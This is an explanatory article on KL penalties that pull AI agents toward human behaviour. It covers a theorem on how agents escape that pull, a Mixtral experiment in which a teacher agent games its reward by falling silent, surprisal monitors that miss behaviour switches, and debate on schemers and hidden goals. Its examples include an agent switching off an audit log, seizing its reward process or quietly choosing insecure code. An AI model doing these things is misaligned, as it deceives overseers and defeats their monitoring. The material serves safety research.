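1. Take any program on the list and add an instruction to behave as before until E happens, and then to find and follow a policy that achieves more than v.
2. The modified program is also on the list, because the list contains every program. It is at most Δ bits longer than the original, so its starting weight is at least 2^-Δ times as large.
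3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions. No record of human behaviour can favour one over the other, so the ratio of their weights stays the same.
4. This is true for every program on the list, so the modified programs together have at least 2^-Δ of the total weight.
5. Once E happens, all the modified programs predict the same reward-seeking policy π. The imitator therefore gives every sequence of actions at least 2^-Δ times the probability that π gives it, and the logarithm of the ratio can't exceed Δ × ln 2, however long the sequence is.

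If Δ were 20 bits, the modified programs would have about a millionth of the weight, and the agent could pursue reward for the rest of its life using 13.9 nats in total. A realistic Δ is probably much larger, since few useful programs fit into 20 bits. But even 1,000 bits is only 693 nats, or less than 0.001 nats per token over a million tokens. The agent also uses none of its budget while it imitates people, so it can wait until something new happens and then use all of it.

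The theorem is alarming only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. Cohen and his co-authors think it often would be, because a capable agent acting in the real world might get the most reward by taking control of the process that computes it and preventing people from interfering. The theorem shows that human caution in the training data would not lead to a large penalty for such a strategy. It does not prove that the strategy exists or that an agent would find it.

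Replacing KL divergence with another measure could make things worse. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any one set of outcomes. With a limit of 0.1 on this distance, the disk agent could switch off the log 10% of the time even if the model were perfect and gave that action a probability of zero. Any finite KL limit would rule this out if the model were perfect.

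### Why more data helps so slowly

The amount of training data does not appear in the limit in Theorem 1. More data can help only by including more of the simple events, so that any event still unprecedented takes a longer program to describe. The paper illustrates this by comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you last month with the simplest new thing that happened to you in your second month of life.

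A second result shows that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof uses the event "the clock has reached step T", which is new whenever it happens. Most large numbers take a long program to write down, but some, such as 10 to the power of 100, take a very short one, and there is always a larger number of this kind.

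This result probably overstates the danger for a real agent, which may stop working long before the clock reaches the next very simple number. In practice, the danger depends on whether anything simple and new happens during the agent's lifetime. The researchers point to self-driving cars, which keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets. An agent that works with people and software will presumably also keep meeting new situations, such as the first message from a new kind of customer.

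### A teacher that falls silent

Solomonoff induction is very different from a neural network, so the researchers tested whether an agent could exploit a real language model in the same way. They used the base model Mixtral-8x7B to play a student in a written conversation, and trained an agent to play the teacher. After each reply from the student, another language model rated how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and this rating was the agent's reward. Each episode lasted 256 tokens. The agent was a small network that read Mixtral's internal state and adjusted its probabilities for the teacher's next token. Unmodified Mixtral was the reference policy.

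A fixed KL penalty did not work well. It was too small to matter once the agent had found a high-reward strategy, and when the researchers raised it enough to prevent this, the agent never learned anything. They therefore gave the agent a KL budget for each episode. At every token, the agent chose what share of its remaining budget to use, and the software mixed the agent's preferred probabilities with Mixtral's to match that amount.

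Three runs had a budget of 20 nats and four had a budget of 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because its agent earned much less reward than the others. Discarding it is reasonable for studying what a well-trained agent does, but the remaining 10-nat runs somewhat overstate how reliably training finds the exploit.

The agents learned to send empty messages as the teacher. The student tends to reply with another empty message, which counts as neutral and scores 0.5. Suppose a friendly exchange takes 50 tokens and a silent one takes 10. An episode then has room for five friendly exchanges, scoring at most 5 points, or 25 silent ones, scoring 12.5. With 20 nats, the agent also switched from double to single spacing, which left room for even more exchanges. With 10 nats, it could not also change the spacing or always keep the student silent, but it still used almost its whole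 budget on switching to empty messages.

The researchers had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often the teacher with the smaller budget won, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral against the 20-nat agent | 88.7% | 96.0% |
| Mixtral against the 10-nat agent | 84.7% | 71.0% |
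| 10-nat agent against the 20-nat agent | 82.3% | 85.7% |

The reference model gives a strategy with a penalty of 10 nats a probability of about 1 in 22,000. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". If they are right, the agent was further from people than from the model of people, as we would expect from the coin example. But they are guessing about the training data, which may include damaged transcripts with many missing lines.

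They also trained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, halving the divergence allowed per token. If the average per token determined how strange the teacher seemed, the longer episodes should have looked more normal. Instead, silence was about as common as before with a budget of 10 nats and more common with a budget of 20. Developers who report only the average divergence per token could therefore miss a complete change of behaviour.

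The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that a base model gives some probability to simple behaviour that people rarely or never exhibit, and that training on rewards can amplify that behaviour. It does not confirm that high-reward strategies are simple in general, because silence was simple for reasons unrelated to this reward. The researchers say Mixtral and their training method were both too weak to test the theorem directly. The experiment covered one task and one base model, and it produced bad teaching rather than a catastrophe. The researchers suggest that the same mechanism helps explain the over-optimisation that Leo Gao and colleagues measured in 2023, in which a flawed reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

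The paper describes all leading language models of its time as trained with a KL penalty towards a predictive model. This can no longer be safely assumed, because RLHF Book's *Lecture 10* presents a training run with no penalty (β = 0) as healthy. A system trained that way avoids this weakness only because it lacks the penalty's protection altogether.

### What a flag would record

A change like the teacher's can be hard to detect from single actions. Suppose the model of people gives a weight of one in a million to the teacher saying nothing from now on, and the remaining weight to an ordinary teacher, who leaves 1% of messages empty. The agent then falls silent for good.

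| Empty message | Surprisal, in nats | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 4.61 | 4.61 |
| 2nd | 4.60 | 9.20 |
| 3rd | 3.92 | 13.12 |
| 4th | 0.68 | 13.81 |
| 5th | 0.01 | 13.82 |
| 6th | 0.0001 | 13.82 |

By the fifth message, the model predicts that this teacher will stay silent, so another empty message has low surprisal. A flag for messages with a probability below 1 in 1,000 (a surprisal above 6.9 nats) would never fire. Average surprisal is even more misleading, because over 1,000 empty messages it is 0.014 nats, compared with an expected 0.056 for an ordinary teacher. The silent agent would therefore look more predictable than a person.

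The running total reveals the switch, because an ordinary teacher would send three empty messages in a row only once in a million times. In a long session, a monitor should instead add up the excess surprisal and reset the total to zero whenever it turns negative. A sudden rise then marks the point where the behaviour changed. Reviewers should also look at what follows that point, since the harm may come from later actions that the model rates as normal.

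The Mixtral runs had the same general pattern, with a large share of the KL divergence occurring in the first few empty messages. The researchers did not test a flag on these runs.

### An imitator that asks for help

To fix this, the paper proposes a different kind of imitation model, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) had already developed in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*. It takes the lowest probability that any plausible program gives to each action, instead of averaging the programs' predictions. These lowest values usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks a person to decide.

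Suppose three programs are plausible models of the administrators, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%.

| Action | Program A | Program B | Program C | Weighted average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.750 | 0.60 |
| Ask the server's owner | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 0.247 | 0.20 |
| Switch off the audit log | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0.003 | 0 |
| Let a person decide | – | – | – | – | 0.20 |

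The ordinary Bayesian imitator assigns a probability of 0.003 to switching off the log, which an agent could amplify. The pessimistic imitator assigns it zero, because two plausible programs predict that administrators never do it. This caution means it needs a person for one decision in five.

A program counts as plausible if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of itself and all programs ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the starting weight of the program that truly describes people, then with a probability of at least 1 − δ, that program remains plausible forever. As long as it does, the lowest probability can never be higher than the true one. Writing m_α for the pessimistic imitator,

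m_α(a) ≤ h(a) for every action a, so D(π ‖ m_α) ≥ D(π ‖ h).

Any policy that stays within a KL budget relative to the pessimistic imitator therefore stays within the same budget relative to real people. The modified programs in the proof of Theorem 1 no longer matter, because a single accurate program can rule out what they predict. The paper calls this stricter rule "Don't do anything I mightn't do". It restores only the protection that a KL budget gives when the developer knows h, so an agent could still make a rare disaster likely.

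The imitator also needs less help as it learns. Cohen and colleagues prove that if θ is the probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

(number of actions) × α^-3 × (24/w + 12),

where w is the starting weight of the true program. Since the sum is finite, the probability of asking has to shrink towards zero. They illustrate this with a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. There are about half a million possible models of the agent, α is 10^-14, and a client quits if the recommendations clearly come from the wrong distribution. In 20 simulations of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client ever quit. Only three steps in eight involved a client's request, so it asked in about 4% of the cases where there was something to decide.

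The proven limit is far weaker than this performance. If all the models start with equal weight, the limit is about 2 × 10^50 for the travel agent, which is too large to be informative about 32,768 steps. Another theorem guarantees that events very unlikely under the human are also unlikely under the imitator. But when the human's probability is already tiny, squaring it lowers the limit on the imitator's probability only about eightfold.

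Both guarantees require that the true description of people is on the list and that the developer chooses α well. Cohen and colleagues can give no general advice on α, because the right value depends on the starting weight of an unknown program. They also expect some mismatch between any computable model and a real person. If no program on the list is accurate, all the plausible ones might give a dangerous action some probability, and the veto would fail.

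There is no practical version for language models. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* suggests that several separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible programs. But the paper is hesitant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the important possibilities. It also acknowledges that staying close to what people would do could limit what a superhuman system achieves, and that a person has to remain available to help.

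### Caution in other parts of the system

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a method that developers can run today if they have several models. It draws an output from one of k models at random and calculates the probability that every model gives to it. It then accepts the output with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities) / (average of all k probabilities).

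After a fixed number of rejections, the method returns nothing. With s = 1 and a single attempt, it returns a given output with the lowest probability that any model assigns to it, as the pessimistic imitator does. The method is meant to be nearly as safe as the safest s models in the group, so it cannot help if all the models share a fault, as models trained on much the same text may well do.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) measures how familiar the situation is instead of how probable the action is. Its agent works alone if the situation is close enough to an earlier one for which the same action is recorded, and otherwise asks for help. The number of requests grows more slowly than the number of steps. This rule would suit cases like Lee Sedol's move 78, where the warning sign was the position rather than the program's own move. But for text or software,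 someone has to define what makes two situations close.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses the mathematics behind Theorem 1 to make an agent cautious. The real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent allows for rewards as low as −L, a very large loss. When a simple event happens for the first time, the agent cannot rule out programs that predict a reward of −L from then on, just as the Bayesian imitator could not rule out programs that start seeking reward. If the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, a trusted mentor takes over. With L = 999, a 0.2% chance of permanent loss is enough to trigger the handover.

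If L is large enough, the agent will never be the first to cause a given simple event, so it will cause a simple kind of disaster only after a mentor has done so. The required L doubles with every extra bit in the event's description. In familiar situations, the agent is free to maximise reward in ways no person would. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that it eventually does at least about as well as its best mentor at almost all times. But it treats good and bad novelties alike, so it may hand over control just before a valuable discovery. It is also impossible to compute exactly, and they report no experiments. They warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor might be unable to stop.

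A more practical approach is to make the reward model pessimistic to avoid overrating answers. This can make a KL penalty unnecessary. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025), policies trained on an ordinary reward model did much better with the penalty than without it. Policies trained on the pessimistic reward model did better without the penalty and performed well despite a large KL divergence.

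### Imitating how people would continue

In 2025, researchers debated whether a KL penalty could stop an AI system from using harmless-looking choices for a hidden purpose. *Unexploitable search*, a post from the UK AI Security Institute, considers tasks with many correct answers, where a misaligned system could choose among the answers to serve its own goal, like the purchasing agent that always picked the supplier tied to its developer. The post's example is a research adviser that makes only sound suggestions but systematically leaves out what the experimenters have overlooked.

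The post proposes training the system in a game. An opponent secretly chooses a test for harmful answers before the system answers. The opponent wins if the answer fails the test and the opponent can produce a similarly good answer that passes. Because the test is hidden from the system, its best strategy is to spread its answers over all good answers, so its choice among them can do little to serve a hidden goal. If every harmful answer has a harmless one of similar quality nearby, at least half of its answers should be harmless.

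In the comments, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued for a KL penalty with a better reference than a base model. Developers would interrupt the system partway through a task and have a person continue from there as effectively and safely as possible. A second model, trained to imitate these continuations, would serve as the reference policy. Greenblatt expected this to discourage actions that look highly anomalous to a human, which are probably more often harmful. He also pointed out that the game's opponent could reverse its tests and reject harmless answers, which would reward the system for being harmful about half the time.

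One of the post's authors replied that harmless solutions usually far outnumber harmful ones, so a system that spread its answers evenly would rarely be harmful. The author also objected that a penalty on actions can reward differences irrelevant to safety, such as variable names in a program. Greenblatt answered that the game had the same problem. After reading the proposal more closely, the author acknowledged misunderstanding it, but was also concerned that it might limit the system to human ability and that it requires a continuing supply of skilled people. The author wanted an experiment comparing a KL penalty with the game.

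Greenblatt's proposal would probably have helped with the silent teacher. Mixtral predicts that a conversation full of empty messages will continue that way, but a person who took over as the teacher would most likely say something. If such people left 1% of messages empty, each empty message would use 4.6 nats, so a budget of 20 nats would allow only four.

*An issue with training schemers with supervised fine-tuning*, a write-up of Greenblatt's ideas, explains why people have to continue text that an AI system started. The reference model might itself be scheming, meaning that it behaves well in training only to pursue other goals later. If it were trained only on complete human answers, it could recognise a machine's mistakes in the text, conclude that its training was over, and give harmful continuations a high probability. Training it on human continuations of machine-written text removes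 this clue. The write-up estimates that collecting continuations of about 200 words would cost less than ten times as much as collecting complete human answers. A KL penalty may require much shorter continuations, which would raise the cost. Readers pointed out that the method closely resembles DAgger, an established imitation learning technique.

Even a perfect reference of this kind would leave a model some room to pursue a hidden goal. If people spread their orders evenly over ten suppliers, always choosing the same one uses 2.3 nats per order, so a budget of 20 nats allows eight orders. If people are equally likely to choose either of two ways to write a piece of code, always choosing the less secure one uses only 0.7 nats each time, so the same budget allows 28 insecure choices, and one may be enough to leave a way into the company's server.

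## Training experiments: keeping systems close to human behaviour

Games are the easiest place to measure what a pull towards human behaviour does in practice, because the result shows how well a system played and recorded games show how closely it resembles people. Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, tested a method called piKL in four games. It chooses the policy π that maximises

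average value − λ × D(π ‖ h),

where the value of a move is the result the program expects from it, and h is an imitation model trained on human games. This is the KL penalty again, with λ instead of β, except that piKL applies it each time the program chooses a move, not during training. The best policy also has the same form as before:

π(a) is proportional to h(a) × exp[value(a)/λ].

A very large λ gives pure imitation. As λ approaches zero, the program simply takes the move with the highest value.

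### Strength and human-likeness in games

For chess and Go, Jacob and colleagues could use AlphaGo's kind of search. Grill and colleagues had shown in 2020 that its bonus for moves with a high prior has nearly the same effect as a penalty for diverging from the prior. The constant c sets how strongly the search favours those moves. The chess program searched with the Maia network for players rated 1900, and the Go program with one trained on about 73,000 professional games. Each ran 50 simulations per move.

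| c | Chess: human moves matched | Chess: score against imitation | Go: human moves matched | Go: score against imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation alone | 53.2% | 50% | 57.8% | 50% |
| 10 | 53.6% | 72% | 58.1% | 73% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 80% | 58.3% | 81% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 88% | 58.5% | 88% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 92% | 58.1% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 94% | 57.1% | 96% |

With a moderate pull, the programs played much better than the imitation model and predicted people slightly better. They were less human-like than the imitation model only when the pull was weakest. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg had found that search made Maia worse at predicting people, but they had used a standard engine's settings, with which the pull was probably too weak.

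The improvement in prediction was larger for strong players and slow games. It was 0.8 percentage points for players rated 1900 in three-minute games and around two points for them in the slowest games, but only 0.2 points for players rated 1100. People with more skill and time plan further ahead, and a network without search fails to predict some of the moves they find that way. Its estimate of human-likeness will be too low for some well-considered human moves.

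The search penalises D(h ‖ π), the reverse of the divergence in piKL's formula. The choice matters for safety because D(h ‖ π) can stay small even if an agent does things that people never do, though Jacob and colleagues did not find the choice critical for their purposes.

The third game was Diplomacy, in which seven players move armies and fleets around a map of Europe and reveal their orders at the same time. Players can hardly win without help from others, even in the "no-press" version, which forbids messages. The program considered up to 30 likely human actions for each player and looked one turn ahead. The table shows the program's average share of the points against six copies of the imitation model.

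| λ | Average score |
|---|---|
| No pull | 46.5% |
| 0.00001 | 46.9% |
| 0.0001 | 49.7% |
| 0.001 | 52.7% |
| 0.01 | 44.2% |
| 0.1 | 21.1% |
| Imitation alone | 14.3% |

At λ = 0.1, the program predicted human orders as well as the imitation model did and played somewhat better. At λ = 0.001, it played better than the program with no pull and predicted people more accurately, by roughly six percentage points. (The standard error of most of these scores is below two points.)

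The formula for the best policy shows how weak this pull is. At λ = 0.001, the best setting in the table, an action's odds increase by a factor of exp(0.01/0.001), or about 22,000, if it raises the expected score by one percentage point. At λ = 0.1, the factor is only 1.1. The best setting therefore mainly breaks ties between actions of nearly equal value, where small errors in the value estimates would otherwise determine the choice.

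A pull this weak guarantees almost nothing about safety. Jacob and colleagues prove that, after enough computation, the divergence is at most the largest possible reward divided by λ. When the maximum reward is 1, this limit is 10 nats at λ = 0.1 and 1,000 nats at λ = 0.001. A divergence of less than 14 nats is enough to make a one-in-a-million event certain. The list of 30 likely actions probably did more than the pull to exclude bizarre orders, but the program with no pull had the same list.

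The fourth game, Hanabi, is fully cooperative. Two players try to lay out cards in order, and each sees only the other's hand, so they depend on hints and shared conventions. The maximum score is 25, but a team that makes three invalid plays gets zero. In the table, both players use the same method.

| λ | Human moves matched | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No pull | 25.3% | 20.2 |
| 0.5 | 56.0% | 23.1 |
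| 1 | 60.2% | 22.6 |
| 2 | 62.4% | 21.6 |
| 10 | about the same as imitation | 15.2 |
| Imitation alone | 63.6% | 8.8 |

A small pull toward human behaviour more than doubled the share of moves that matched human moves and raised the score by almost three points. Beyond that, each further gain in human-likeness lowered the score.

The imitation model's low score comes largely from rare moves. The model scored 19.7 when it always played its most probable move, but when it chose moves in proportion to their probabilities, it occasionally made blunders that lost the team everything. A developer who wants a safe system therefore can't rely on imitation alone, since an accurate imitation model also reproduces the rare, disastrous mistakes that people make.

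In teamwork, the pull also helped because each player's search assumed that the partner would play like the imitation model, which is badly wrong if the partner searches with no pull. The difference was much smaller when only one player searched and both always took their top choice, with scores of 23.1 at λ = 0.5 and 22.8 with no pull.

### Playing with people

Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, built piKL into training. Their agent, Diplodocus, learned by playing against itself while being pulled towards a fixed imitation model throughout. They assumed that players differ in how closely they follow human habits, so they modelled players with a range of values for λ. But Diplodocus chose its own moves with a low λ, which made it less human-like than the players it was trained to expect.

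The researchers compared Diplodocus with two agents that had no pull: DORA, which learned from scratch, and DNVI, which started from networks trained on human games. In games among a mixed group of programs, two versions of Diplodocus scored 28% and 29%, DNVI 15% and DORA 13%. DNVI and DORA both moved away from human play during training, while Diplodocus-High kept predicting human moves well. Starting from human behaviour, as language models also do before their training on rewards, was therefore not enough to keep an agent close to it.

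Bakhtin and colleagues then ran 200 games with 62 people. Each game had six people and one agent, and nobody knew which player was the agent. Among the 43 participants with at least five games, the two versions of Diplodocus ranked first and third, and DORA ranked 32nd. The top players' average scores were too close to show that Diplodocus is better than the best people, but DORA scored far lower. DORA's method had produced superhuman play in a two-player version of the game, so DORA seems to be weak at dealing with people.

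Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022) did similar work in Hanabi in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*. One stage of their method subtracts 0.1 times a move's surprisal from its expected score. A move that people make once in 10,000 times loses 0.92 points, so to be preferred it must be expected to score almost one card more than a move that people always make. Carey had warned that maximising such a sum gives no useful safety guarantee, but Hu, Wu and colleagues were aiming for good teamwork.

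The comparison agent had learned to play as well as possible with an imitation model, without any pull toward human behaviour. It scored 23.2 with that model but only 16.7 with 56 people of mixed skill, which suggests that it had partly learned to exploit the model's errors. Hu and colleagues' agent scored 17.2 with the same people, too small a difference to be meaningful. In repeated games with experts, it scored 22.2, compared with 21.2 for the comparison agent, and achieved a perfect game 32% of the time, compared with 23%. Both differences are in the expected direction, but neither is statistically significant by the usual standard (p = 0.097 and 0.058).

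In all these games, the score measured what the designers wanted, so there was no faulty reward to exploit. The experiments show that keeping an agent close to human behaviour can make it a better partner, but they do not test whether this prevents reward hacking.

### True quality rises and then falls

Language models provide that test, because their rewards often come from a model that only approximates human judgement. For *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) needed far more judgements than people could supply at a reasonable cost, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model instead of human raters. This "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models were trained on most of these comparisons. The researchers then optimised a language model against the smaller models and tracked how the gold model scored its answers.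 The language model had first been trained to imitate human demonstrations, so as it moved away from its starting point, it also moved away from an imitation model.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning, and the other was best-of-n, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold score closely followed

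best-of-n: d × (a − b × d),

reinforcement learning: d × (a − b × ln d),

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. Both formulas describe a rise followed by a fall. For best-of-n, the peak is at d = a/(2b) and the whole gain is gone at d = a/b, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the peak is where ln d = a/b − 1 and the gain is gone where ln d = a/b. Here d has grown by a factor of e, so the KL divergence is about 7.4 times as large. If quality peaked at 50 nats, the model would be back where it started at about 370 nats.

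Gao and colleagues chose their formula for best-of-n using values of n up to 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats. The formula then correctly predicted results for n up to 60,000, about 10 nats. Because best-of-n is nearly the same as a quantilizer with q = 1/n, this is also evidence that a quantilizer's outputs can get worse when q becomes too small.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were always better in its training data, it may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. This supports using a human-likeness flag, because rewards are less trustworthy for unusual answers. However, larger reward models and more comparisons delayed the fall, so it doesn't begin at a fixed distance from human text. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the KL budget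 should depend on the number of comparisons.

In this experiment, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved, whether or not the KL penalty was applied. The penalty only made the model settle earlier, which a developer could also achieve by stopping training early. At a given distance, it also raised the flawed score, which widened the gap between apparent and true quality. Gao and colleagues therefore switched the penalty off in their other experiments. They caution that the result may be sensitive to the settings of the training algorithm.

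Fresh feedback may help more. If developers collect new comparisons k times during training and the constants stay the same, the formula for reinforcement learning gains an extra term, b × d × ln k. The peak then moves to k times the distance, or k² times the KL divergence, so two rounds of feedback would allow four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction.

The same pattern appears in methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement learning formula to these methods, using GPT-4's judgements to measure quality. It also reports that models with a smaller KL budget relied more on simple features such as length. A tight budget may therefore encourage crude tricks, perhaps because they require few changes.

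### Reasoning models without the penalty

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that developers who train on a learned reward model typically still use the penalty. Many developers of reasoning models, which write out long chains of steps before answering, have dropped it.

*DAPO* (2025), an influential paper on a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, argues that a model can diverge a great deal from its starting point while it learns long reasoning, so restricting that divergence "is not necessary". The argument is about performance and assumes that the divergence is desirable. That is plausible for mathematics, where the starting model solved almost none of the competition problems in the test. The reward was also harder to exploit than a learned one, because a fixed rule compared the model's final answer with the correct answer.

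The model's score on those problems reached 50%, compared with 30% for a basic version of the training. But the paper credits this improvement to five other changes and does not separately measure the effect of removing the penalty. Even so, *UloRL* (2025) follows *DAPO* in removing the penalty, and *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) uses the method as its default.

*PrAg-PO* (2026) offers more direct evidence of the penalty's drawbacks. With a larger penalty, small models could train for longer on mathematics before their performance collapsed, but their accuracy was substantially lower than with the paper's own method. *PrAg-PO* attributes the lower accuracy to the penalty keeping the models too close to the base model and restricting exploration.

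Some researchers keep the penalty even when a program can check the answers. *UpSkill* (2026), a method for making a model's answers more varied, penalises divergence from the base model, partly because this helps satisfy an assumption in its theory. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that without a penalty, the training objective does not involve the base model, so the model may lose abilities it already had. These examples come from published research and may not represent the largest commercial systems. *DAPO* notes that the developers of leading reasoning models conceal key details of their training.

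Training without a KL penalty usually still limits how much a model changes at once. *DAPO* uses clipping, which removes the incentive to raise a token's probability by more than a set factor in one round. The usual factor is 1.2, so a probability of 1% could rise only to 1.2%. *DAPO* raises the factor to 1.28 because the usual limit held back unlikely tokens that might be worth exploring.

Clipping compares the model with its own recent version, not with people, so small changes can accumulate. Even if clipping strictly limited each round's increase to a factor of 1.28, a command with a probability of 1 in 10,000 could reach 1 in 10 after 28 rounds. A limit on recent change may still be useful, though. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a similar restriction seemed to cause less over-optimisation than an explicit KL penalty, but they did not know why.

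A reward that depends only on the final answer does not directly encourage readable reasoning. *DAPO* reports that very long samples often contained gibberish and repeated words. It attributes this to the original algorithm, which gave tokens in long answers too little weight for training to discourage such patterns. It proposes weighting every token equally rather than restoring the penalty.

A developer could measure this kind of drift by scoring the reasoning with the base model. Training with a KL penalty already produces these scores, because the penalty compares the trained model's log probability for each token with the base model's. But the average surprisal could look normal for very bad text. If a quarter of the tokens are gibberish with a surprisal of 8 nats and the rest are repetitions with almost none, the average is about 2 nats per token, which could easily match ordinary prose.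 The developer would have to score short passages separately and look for values that are too low as well as too high.

### Penalising only suspicious samples

Applying a KL penalty to every output slows useful learning, but removing it leaves the model free to exploit the reward. For image generators, *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proposes flagging about 10% of the images in each batch and applying the penalty only to those.

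Their flag does not measure human-likeness. It compares the reward used in training with two other reward models:

suspicion = rank by the training reward − average rank by the other two,

where an image's rank is the share of the batch that it beats. Suppose the training reward measures only whether the text in an image is legible. An image that beats 95% of the batch on this measure, but only 20% and 30% according to the other models, has a suspicion of 0.95 − 0.25 = 0.70. An unusual image that all three models like has a low suspicion, so the model can learn from it freely.

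The table shows results for two training tasks: producing legible text and following detailed instructions. HPSv3 is a model of human preferences that was not used in training or flagging.

| Training | Legible text | HPSv3 after text training | Instructions followed | HPSv3 after instruction training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 9.70 | 0.63 | 9.70 |
| No penalty | 0.92 | 8.32 | 0.94 | 6.91 |
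| Penalty on all images | 0.86 | 9.89 | 0.81 | 10.17 |
| GARDO without its diversity bonus | 0.91 | 9.22 | 0.95 | 8.61 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 0.95 | 9.27 |

GARDO learned the tasks about as well as training without a penalty and lost much less image quality. The uniform penalty protected quality best but slowed learning. On the second task, GARDO's images were still worse than the original model's on this measure, so GARDO reduced reward hacking without eliminating it. A bonus for varied images accounts for part of GARDO's advantage.

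GARDO also helped the model draw more objects than its training images contained. After training on images with one to nine objects, the model drew exactly ten 38% of the time with GARDO, compared with 28% without a penalty and 9% with a strong uniform penalty. The original model did so 1% of the time.

For safety, the riskiest part of GARDO is that it regularly replaces the reference policy with the current model, so training then pulls the model towards its own recent behaviour. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) analyses repeated training of this kind, in which each round uses the previous round's result as its reference. If the disk agent's reward is higher by 1 for switching off the audit log, and β is 0.5, each round multiplies the odds of that action by e², or about 7.4. Starting from 1 in 10,000, the probability is still below 0.1% after one round but reaches 69% after five.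 With a fixed reference, it would stay below 0.1%.

A language model developer could adopt the flag without the moving reference. The penalty would then apply where reward models disagree, and the human-likeness estimate would determine its size.

### Wording and plans

A common suspicion about the KL penalty is that it keeps a model's sentences natural but hardly affects its plans. A model could then write fluent, human-sounding paragraphs that lead to blatant reward hacking. The mathematics partly supports this. *Potential emergence in LLM agents* uses the chain rule for KL divergence, which splits the total into two parts when each response belongs to one class. If the classes are plans, then

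D(π ‖ h) = divergence in the choice of plan + average divergence in wording, given the plan.

Neither part can be negative, so the penalty does apply to plans. But it applies to a plan only once and to wording at every token.

Suppose the disk agent always switches off the audit log, which the reference policy does once in 10,000 times. This adds 9.2 nats to the divergence from the reference policy. Suppose the agent also writes a 500-token report in a slightly unusual style that adds 0.1 nats per token. The style adds 50 nats in total, more than five times as much as the harmful decision. With β = 0.1, the penalty is 0.92 points of reward for switching off the log and 5 points for the style. If each would raise the reward by two points before the penalty, the agent would switch off the log but write the report in an ordinary style.

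Gao and colleagues also argue that a small, well-aimed change could alter a model's behaviour substantially within a small KL budget. Cohen and colleagues trained a teacher to fall silent, and 10 nats were enough for this new strategy. This is evidence from only one experiment. A broader test would sort the responses of several trained models by plan and measure both parts of the divergence.

Developers could also penalise the choice of plan by itself. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) analyses a penalty that considers only whether an answer is good or bad. Under such a penalty, the agent could change its style or find a new kind of good answer without being penalised. However, someone has to label the answers, and anyone who can do that reliably could reward the good ones instead. The penalty also applies when answers improve. If 20% of the reference policy's answers are bad and training has reduced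 the share to 5%, the penalty pushes it back up towards 20%.

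## What is lost when unusual outputs are held back

A rule that holds back unusual outputs will also hold back some good ideas. The loss is large if one unusual output in three improves on what people would have done, and very small if only one in a thousand does. Board games offer the best evidence on how often this happens, because a strong program can grade every move.

### New moves in Go

Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, graded more than 5.8 million moves from professional Go games played between 1950 and 2021. KataGo estimated the player's chance of winning after the actual move and after the move it would have chosen itself. The score, with both chances in percent, is

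quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move).

The study covers the first 60 moves of each game. It counts a move as novel if it is the first in its game to create a sequence not found in any earlier game in the collection. The table shows average move quality in percentage points, relative to familiar moves played before superhuman programs appeared in 2016 and 2017, and adjusted for differences between players and between stages of the game.

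| Period | Familiar moves | Novel moves |
|---|---|---|
| Before superhuman programs | 0 | −0.61 |
| After | +0.60 | +0.50 |

When professional players left known sequences, they used to lose about 0.6 points of winning chances on average. After 2016 they lost only about 0.1 points, and they left known sequences earlier in the game. Even then, novel moves were no better than familiar ones on average. But an average doesn't show how many of the novel moves were improvements, and some of the familiar moves of the later period must have been novel when somebody first played them.

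Professionals seem to have learned something more general from the programs than a list of moves. When Shin and colleagues removed the roughly 40% of moves that matched KataGo's choice, the quality of the rest still rose after 2016. The quality of moves 21 to 50 also rose, and by that point 99% of games have left every known sequence. Finally, they added 600,000 moves from games between programs to the record, dated just before 2016, so that copied openings would no longer count as new, and the rise in novelty hardly changed.

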